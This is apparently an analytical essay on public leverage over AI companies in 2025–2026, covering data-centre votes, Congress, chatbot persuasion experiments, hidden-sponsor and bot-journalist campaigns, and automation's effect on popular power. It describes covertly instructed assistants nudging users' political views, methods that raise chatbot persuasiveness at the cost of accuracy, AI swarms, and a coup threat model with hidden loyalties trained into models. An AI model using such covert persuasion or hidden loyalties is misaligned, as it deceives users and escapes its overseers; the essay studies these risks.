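In Texas the campaign changed a decision, though not for long. In November 2025 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state "the epicenter of AI development". In July 2026 his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called for a halt to new data centre approvals until the legislature passed protections. By August, 57% of registered Texas voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community and 30% said they would support one, according to a poll cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

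Hinojosa called the halt "a scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it right after the election. Abbott lost, and about two weeks later the regulator, on instructions from his office, began issuing permits again and approved a $24 billion SpaceX project. An automated system had also kept issuing construction permits for a month after the September order, although officials later suspended the 17 it had granted to data centres.

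Abbott changed his policy while he needed votes, then reversed the change once he no longer needed them. Public pressure is the most plausible explanation for both decisions, though his office said an investigation into the projects had finished. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has promised her own moratorium, so developers have until then to get permits.

Georgians had another way to act, because they elect the five commissioners who regulate the state's electricity companies. They can hold those commissioners responsible for electricity bills without waiting for Congress. Democrats won two of the seats in 2025 and a third in November, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock.

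### Why Congress did so little

Americans widely support regulating AI companies, but they cannot put a federal law on the ballot. They depend on several hundred legislators to pass one, and most of those legislators win or lose elections on other issues.

Congress did pass one notable law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Meta and other large platforms supported it, so legislators could please the public without fighting the industry.

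Wider rules for AI developers faced several obstacles. Republican leaders, who largely decided which bills got a vote in the House, wanted any general AI law to include preemption, so a bill with only safeguards had little chance of reaching the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 of the 100 members, so a minority can block a bill that most senators support. President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI, could veto whatever passed.

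Congress could easily delay because most of the year's alarming AI incidents became public in the summer and autumn, and by September 28 the Senate was in its last week of work before the election, according to News From The States. Any bill that both chambers have not passed when the new Congress meets in early January will lapse. If that happens to the House's September bill on electricity costs, its supporters will have to start again.

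Democratic control removes the first of these obstacles. Party leaders can schedule votes on safety bills, and some are more ambitious than their candidates were. According to McLaren's report, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for House debates, called for "an immediate change to the status quo", and other incoming leaders joined calls for a national moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Congress could attach weaker provisions to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

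Committees can also investigate companies without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal safety warnings, which might increase public pressure, but it cannot force the company to act on them.

### Whose preferences does federal policy follow?

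Popular proposals often fail in Washington, on AI and on other issues. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of the problem. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income), and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

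Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income people seemed to matter a lot. But those people often want the same things as the affluent, so Gilens and Page put all three groups in one statistical model. The coefficients estimate how much the probability of adoption rises as support goes from its lowest value to its highest, with the other groups' positions held constant:

| Whose preferences | Alone | With the others in the model |
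|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The 0.03 estimate for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy and got what they wanted mostly when the affluent or organised interests wanted it too.

The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent people disagree too rarely for the model to support so strong a conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed in about 90% of cases. On the 185 proposals where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a difference of about 11 proposals over two decades. The original model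 also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Counting wins also has a weakness, because it treats a 51% majority the same as an 80% majority, whereas the original model accounts for the level of support. The dispute matters less for AI regulation, because nobody has shown that affluent Americans disagree with everyone else about regulating AI.

Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. So it is not surprising that Congress failed to act on AI in the year or two after the subject became prominent, and it may still act. The comparison is limited because the data end in 2002, before super PACs existed, and cover only national policy, not local decisions like the one in Wilmington, where residents cast the deciding votes themselves.

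### How the cases meet the four criteria

The table applies the four criteria for the leverage hypothesis. It counts parties and candidates as powerful groups, which gives the hypothesis its best chance of being supported.

| Case | Rivals paid to shape opinion | Opinion changed a decision | Change went against the better-funded side | Division among the powerful helped to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
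| Binding local votes and refused permits | Partly, through party advertising | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Advisory votes | Partly | Not so far | No change yet | No change yet |
| Texas permit halt | Yes, in the governor's race | Yes, for two months | Yes, while it lasted | Yes, between the candidates |
| Ohio Senate race | Mostly one side: Democrats | Candidates' positions only | Slightly | Yes, between the parties |
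| Federal safety rules for developers | Yes | No | No | No change to explain |

The local votes were the public's clearest victories. They also owe the least to division among the powerful, since the rival AI companies all need data centres. The opposition came largely from residents with petitions. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to Ruddock. Kump notes that the group's founder has said at least 65% of its volunteers are long-standing Republicans, so they were unlikely to be following the Democrats' advertising. The parties joined in later and probably made the issue more prominent, but six local votes had gone against data centres before November 3.

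By the election, the public had gained nothing binding on federal safety rules, where the companies were most divided and both networks had spent heavily. Division among the companies was therefore not enough to give the public leverage in Washington, and townspeople had leverage without it. Towns had legal power over what developers could build there, and residents could use a petition to take the decision away from their council. That power depends on state law, and West Virginia's Senate voted 32–1 to remove it for certified data centres.

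## Can the rivals manufacture the opinion they are competing for?

The leverage hypothesis assumes that a company seeking the public's support must give people something in return, such as stricter safety rules or lower electricity bills. If the company could produce that support cheaply with advertisements, chatbots or invented supporters, it would have no reason to give them anything. Politicians might still follow public opinion, but they would in effect be following whoever had paid to create it. The strength of this objection depends on how much a message changes the opinions of the people who receive it, how many people receive it, and how long the change lasts.

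### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Conventional campaigns are bad at changing votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments, most of which compared randomly chosen voters whom a campaign had contacted with voters it had left alone. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The two political scientists also ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero. Contact several months before an election sometimes worked at first, but the effect had faded by Election Day, according to Mother Jones's account of the research.

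Estimates for advertising are only slightly higher. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and concluded in 2020 that the effects were small regardless of the message, sender or audience.

Voters are hardest to persuade in general elections, because most of them choose by party label. They can't do that in primaries and local referendums, and the AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. Campaigns can also win more votes by targeting the right people. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing group linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained 5.6 more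 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition.

### What a chatbot can do in a conversation

Chatbots have had much larger effects on people who agree to talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 AI models argued for assigned positions in typed conversations that averaged nine minutes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), which *Nature* published at the same time, chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models against skilled human persuaders.

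| Experiment | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 responses from UK adults, 707 political issues | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of the effect after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | 2,306 Americans, Harris against Trump | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third after a month |
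| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 people whom the researchers contacted again | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans, after 5–10 months |

Results from the *Nature* study suggest that chatbots are most persuasive where opinions are least settled. They moved people by two or three points in a presidential race, but by double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Vargiu and Nai. In Canada, people who had talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to one supporting Pierre Poilievre. That gap overstates the effect of either chatbot alone, because the two were pushing in opposite directions. Support for Carney among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot was 5 points higher after the conversation than before.

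Most people haven't thought much about whether federal law should override state AI laws, so their views on preemption are probably easier to change than their votes for president, and may be easier to change than their general unease about AI.

The most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* experiments made the most factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger OpenAI model. A campaign or a small volunteer group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier developer's cooperation.

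Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told one version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive.

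Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, people were about as likely to feel lied to when a large share of a persuader's claims were false as when a small share were. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

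Getting people to act is a separate skill from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two studies, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

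This may favour AI companies' critics. Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI, so a tool that turns agreement into signatures has more potential signers among supporters of regulation than among opponents. Residents collecting names for a ballot measure against a data centre could also use it.

### Getting people to listen

All these experiments relied on people whom researchers had recruited to have the conversation. Without that, a campaign has to multiply its effect on each listener by the share of the public that listens. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 5% of voters talk to it:

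0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points across all voters

If 40% of the change lasts a month, 0.2 points remain. An advertisement that changes each viewer's opinion far less can match that by reaching nearly everyone.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who came to it for other things. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used a normal assistant for the same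 eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which was within the margin of error. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect from the covert persuasion.

The covert arguments often had no chance to work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant. By the end, 40% had still seen none. But lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many opportunities to make these arguments were no more persuaded than others. A passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the secretly instructed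 assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

People rarely bring up politics with assistants on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

A real campaign also has opponents, whereas each participant in the *Nature* experiments talked to a chatbot on one side, knowing beforehand that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). If both AI networks ran equally good chatbots and reached the same voters, their effects would probably largely cancel out. Division among the powerful therefore gives the public some protection against manufactured opinion, as long as both sides can afford to reach voters.

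### Invented crowds

A sponsor can also make public opinion look different without changing it. In January 2026 *Science* published a warning by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues about "AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions. Older fake accounts could often be detected because they posted identical text, but a swarm could write something different from each account. It would not need to win arguments to have an effect, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and officials judge what voters want partly by the messages they receive.

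The cases on record fall short of that warning. In July 2024 the US Justice Department identified 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian operation using AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American. According to OpenAI, the Chinese accounts that posted against American data centres in 2026 barely reached anyone outside their own network. Neither case shows fake accounts changing public opinion. But investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than good ones, so the record may understate what is possible.

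Officials are an easier target than the public. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. The commission's majority already intended to repeal the rules, so the comments probably helped it justify the decision rather than changing its mind. AI makes fake comments easier to vary and harder to detect, and officials who can't tell which comments are real may start ignoring all of them. The ballot measures on data centres were less exposed to such fakery, because election officials check petition signatures and only registered voters can vote.

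### Campaigns that hid their sponsors

Most of the documented deception over AI policy has used real people who did not reveal, or did not know, who was paying. In California, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition emailed child-safety organisations in March 2026 to ask them to support its proposals. The emails did not mention OpenAI's involvement. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that several participants were shocked to learn of the company's funding. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed ballot measure.

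Anyone could have found the coalition's sponsor in state records. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California filing from January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI" and others. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that OpenAI had also announced its support for the measure that month, alongside the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The deception was in asking other groups for help without telling them whom they would be helping.

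The funding mattered to them because the measure was disputed. That month EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least two members left the coalition after its funding became known, according to *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom under its own name to support a different bill on children and chatbots.

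Other campaigns paid social media influencers. In the spring WIRED reported that Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit, was paying them to praise American AI and warn about China's. *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, in IBTimes UK, summarised the story. As the newsletter Obsolete noted, OpenAI told WIRED that it had given the group no funding or other support, although the group's director had named the company as a funder in text messages.

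The practice continued after that report. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it, noticed that the links in their posts passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. Many of the final web addresses included the name of Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns, the latest ending on November 10.

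Only one of the posts both disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action, the non-profit backed by David Sacks. The messages ranged from support for selling Nvidia's chips to China to attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Since Build American AI's backers include OpenAI's president, the attacks on OpenAI suggest that more than one client was paying. The tracking links are strong evidence that the posts were commercial, but they don't identify who paid for most of them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is not neutral either, because its publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies.

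In a third case, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an interview request in April from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen did not exist. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site had published 94 articles since December and that a detection tool rated 69% of them as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but Johnston also found the site's code for generating articles.

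The site attacked critics of AI and asked clients of one critic, the journalist John Sherman, whether they would keep working with his firm. It could therefore pressure campaigners even if few people read its articles. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Johnston tied the site to a public relations firm, Novus. Novus's clients include the consultancy Targeted Victory, which has connections with Leading the Future, a possible sponsor of the site. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun". The site also published favourable coverage of drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate campaigns, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, so its operators may have been serving several clients.

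Sponsors have good reason to hide their role. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less if they had first heard that it was politically biased. Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to matter less, as Hackenburg and colleagues note that labels identifying messages as AI-generated have not been found to weaken them. Rules that require sponsors to identify themselves may therefore protect the public better than labels on AI-written text.

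### Buying advertisements and controlling the assistant

The best-funded AI campaigns of 2026 did not make AI popular. In October, Sledge reported that AI super PACs were changing their tactics because of hostility from both parties. This change, like Build American AI's offer on electricity costs, suggests that the campaigns had to adapt to hostility they could not simply remove.

But this is a weak test of the objection. The networks spent much of their money on advertisements that never mentioned AI, and some of it opposing each other. No one knows how unpopular AI would have become without the industry's campaigns. There is also no sign that either network drew millions of voters into the long conversations that worked best in experiments.

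Frontier developers also have a kind of influence that no one can buy through advertising. People come to an assistant for help, so its developer already has their attention, while an advertiser has to pay to interrupt people, who usually know they are being sold something. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies supplying them could decide which positions those models would argue for. A developer could also influence which sources an assistant relies on, or what it leaves out, when someone asks about an AI law.

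The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of this power so far, and its result is partly reassuring. They chose a subject on which views should be easy to change and paid people to use the assistant often, both of which should have made the covert arguments more effective. But they changed only the assistant's instructions. A developer could train a model to persuade, slant its answers on many subjects at once, and continue for years with users who trusted it, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

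A company would find it difficult to keep a chatbot's bias secret. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press quickly reported it. A subtler bias would take longer to find, but outside auditors could ask assistants the same questions every week and compare the answers.

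Competitors would have reason to publicise what the auditors found, and users could switch, as some did after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. This protection depends on the companies disagreeing. If Anthropic slanted Claude's answers in favour of stricter safety laws, for example, OpenAI would gain by exposing it. But if every assistant played down the costs to residents of data centres, which all the developers need, no rival would have the same motive to object, and switching would not help. Residents could still check the assistants' claims against their electricity bills.

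## Would this leverage last if human labour were no longer needed?

Everyone who put pressure on AI companies in 2026 lived in an economy that ran on human work. OpenAI needed engineers, the Pentagon needed soldiers, and governments raised much of their revenue by taxing workers. Under full automation, none of this would be true, and some of the ways public opinion turns into pressure would disappear. Others depend on labour only indirectly, so it is harder to judge whether they would last.

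### What each channel depends on

| Channel | What it did in 2025 and 2026 | What it depends on | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Restricted data centres in dozens of places; paused Texas permits for two months; produced no federal safety law by the election | Honest counting, and officials who obey the result | Could survive if those who control the machines accept the result |
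| Consumer spending | Helped to add a few lines to OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Household income, and a rival to switch to | Weak, unless people have an income that doesn't come from work |
| Local permission to build | Stopped some data centres | Laws that give towns power over land | Machines would still need sites, but a state could remove the towns' power |
| Employees | Helped to stop a $25 million donation | The company's need for its staff | Gone |
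| Courts | Struck down most of the penalties on Anthropic; let eight states sue OpenAI | Companies and officials who obey judges | Could survive on the same condition as votes |
| Investors | No visible pressure for stricter safety | Companies' need for outside capital | Could survive for people who own shares |
| Threat of disorder | No visible part in any decision | Large numbers, and soldiers or police who may refuse orders | Largely gone |

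Consumers get most of their money from work. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappeared but the government sent everyone a regular payment, a boycott would still reduce companies' sales. But the government could also cut the payment, so people's leverage as consumers would depend on their votes. Boycotts would also matter less if companies were by then selling mostly to one another, which is possible.

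Boycotts were fairly weak even in 2026. The QuitGPT campaign said in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is less than half the number the campaign had earlier counted as taking action over the Pentagon deal.

Leverage from local permission looks more likely to last, because machines need land and electricity however few people work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that landlords and energy companies will earn more than ever in an automated economy. A farmer who owns a good site could hold out for a high price. But the neighbours have only the powers that the law gives their town, and a state can remove those, as West Virginia has already done.

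Ordinary people influence investors mostly through the other channels, by threatening a company with lost customers, fines or refused permits. If those threats weakened, investors would have less to worry about. Owning shares would help, but people with no savings when their wages stop will own very few.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

The clearest case of employees changing what an AI company's leader did with political money is that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that the second half would arrive by the end of March. It did not arrive by then or in the following quarter.

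Also in February, the week Anthropic announced its first gift to the other side, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told staff that the company would not make similar donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that employees could still support whomever they liked. That policy covered Brockman, who was giving his own money, and later his critics.

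Some employees saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. They pressed Lehane about it in May, and Brockman told an interviewer that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a statement distancing the company from the group. Ten days after OpenAI published the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

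The public learned of this only on September 30. Some of the company's staff had meanwhile decided to fund the other side, jointly pledging over $200,000 in July to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

Staff pressure is the most likely reason for Brockman's decision, since he cited it himself when he wrote to them. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. More than a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging their party to refuse Leading the Future's money, but *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) dates it to September, too late to have affected the decision. It is harder to explain why the payment was already late before the May meeting. Brockman may have had doubts for his own reasons, or staff may have been complaining for longer than the published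 accounts show.

The missing $25 million was about a third of what the network's three main super PACs had raised by summer. Its loss probably changed few races, because the network still had plenty of unspent money in October. Hashim and Irwin think Brockman and Lehane underestimated how angry their own staff would be.

Employees had this influence because OpenAI could not easily replace them. *The Intelligence Curse* illustrates this bargaining power with Silicon Valley, where companies offer free laundry and restaurant meals because rivals want the same engineers. Those engineers can also demand a say in politics. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, hundreds of employees supported him (Abrams and Williams (2023), in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*). Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft,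 which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. In both cases, competition between companies helped the employees because it gave them other places to work.

But these are some of the best-paid workers in the world, and a cleaner or call-centre agent at the same company could not have stopped the donation, so this counts as popular leverage only loosely. Their leverage could also disappear long before full automation, because frontier developers are trying to automate AI research. Hashim and Irwin quote Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. If that happens, the staff who pushed Brockman may be among the first workers to lose their bargaining power.

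A company without employees would also have nobody to leak its secrets. Lovely's account relied on internal Slack messages. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, but only people who work there can use that protection.

### The case that popular power would collapse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions on their side explicitly, by voting, boycotting and striking, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, even if it never asks their opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this implicit control because they have never lived without it.

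In their account, AI weakens a state's dependence on its citizens in three ways. Taxes come increasingly from AI profits, so the state loses less when citizens do badly. Machines take over policing, surveillance and fighting, which removes soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems also draft and interpret laws, which may become so numerous and complex that citizens can no longer follow them without an AI's help.

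People could lose this leverage without anyone planning it, because a government that kept human soldiers and officials would fall behind one that replaced them, and a company that kept human managers would lose business. These losses of influence also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. People might keep voting, and even live comfortably, while the results mattered less and less.

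*The Intelligence Curse* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. It argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people produce a return, usually through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. Governments funded by oil or minerals need that return less. The essays put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI companies would presumably pay much more in corporate taxes, and the essays suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from these taxes, which was only 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022.

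But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

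That explanation is bad news for people in an automated economy, because Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt hopeless. They also note that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it passes. And an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, whereas a fully automated state would not.

A third work, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has normally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Insiders at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts.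 Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to develop better plans, weapons and cyberattacks.

Division among the powerful matters most in the last of these cases. If several companies and parts of government have equally good systems, no single group can easily overpower the rest, and the paper recommends sharing access for that reason. But this balance protects the groups that have the systems. Everyone else may avoid a dictator and still have no influence over those groups.

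The arguments in all three works depend on AI replacing people in nearly every important job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Social conflict could interrupt it, and the town votes against data centres are a small example. These votes do not yet seem enough to stop automation, since developers can usually build somewhere else. If automation were only partial, however, a state that needed even a tenth of its citizens as soldiers or technicians would still have to worry about what that tenth thought.

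### Why votes and law might outlast work

The influence of retired people suggests that political power does not require a job. They produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Courts also protect children and people too ill to work. If people have votes and rights because they are citizens, they keep those votes and rights when they lose their jobs.

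But pensioners rely on other people to enforce election results. Clerks count the ballots, and police and soldiers take orders from the winner. A president who ignored an election would have to persuade these people to go along. Under full automation, machines would do all this work, and whether an election result took effect would depend on how they were instructed.

Those instructions could be good ones. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties. An army of machines that reliably followed the law might protect an election better than human soldiers, who sometimes take part in coups. Someone would have to install and verify those rules before the machines replaced the soldiers, and prevent anyone from secretly changing them later.

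The experience of oil states partly supports this. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials when it struck oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* concludes that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. But Norway never stopped needing its workers, so its success does not show that democracy can survive when workers are no longer needed.

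Rivals may also want public approval for reasons unrelated to work. When two powerful groups disagree about who may give orders, each benefits from a claim to authority that outsiders accept, and winning an election provides a strong claim. Appeals to the public were common in the contests of 2026, including Hegseth's to the American people. OpenAI wrote in its June statement that governments, workers and the public, among others, should shape AI's future, "not any one company or organization".

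Legitimacy gives the public leverage only if someone with the power to refuse cares about it. In 2026 that included voters, judges, staff and foreign governments. Under full automation it might include only the other rivals. They could still prefer a vote to a fight, especially if they were evenly matched and a fight would destroy what they were fighting over. Voters could then ask for something in return for settling the dispute. A clearly stronger rival would have much less reason to agree to a vote. It might also find it easier to hold an election it could not lose, or to use AI persuasion on the voters.

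### Why elites gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, most Western elites extended the vote to people who had been shut out of politics. Economists disagree about why, and the answer bears on whether division among the powerful is enough to sustain popular leverage.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, say that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. Angry crowds would not have trusted a promise of money, because everyone knew the elite could stop paying once the crowds went home. The vote made the promise believable because it let poorer people set taxes themselves and was hard to take back.

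Their model can be put into numbers. Suppose that a poor person has an income of 1.0 a year when the elite share nothing, 1.5 when they share as much as taxes can raise, and 1.4 after a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth. Suppose also that people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Revolt is possible only in some years, a fraction q of them, and without the vote the elite pay only in those years. When revolt is possible, their offer is worth the equivalent of this much a year:

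1.05 + 0.45q

The offer beats revolution only if q is above about 0.78. If workers can threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, the offer is worth 1.46 and the elite can keep power by paying for welfare. If workers can do so in only one year out of ten, the offer is worth 1.10, and they will revolt unless they get the vote, which secures 1.5 every year. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

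If q falls to zero, as it might when machines do the policing, the elite in this model share nothing and give nobody the vote. The poor person's 1.0 would also shrink, because part of it comes from skills that nobody would need any more.

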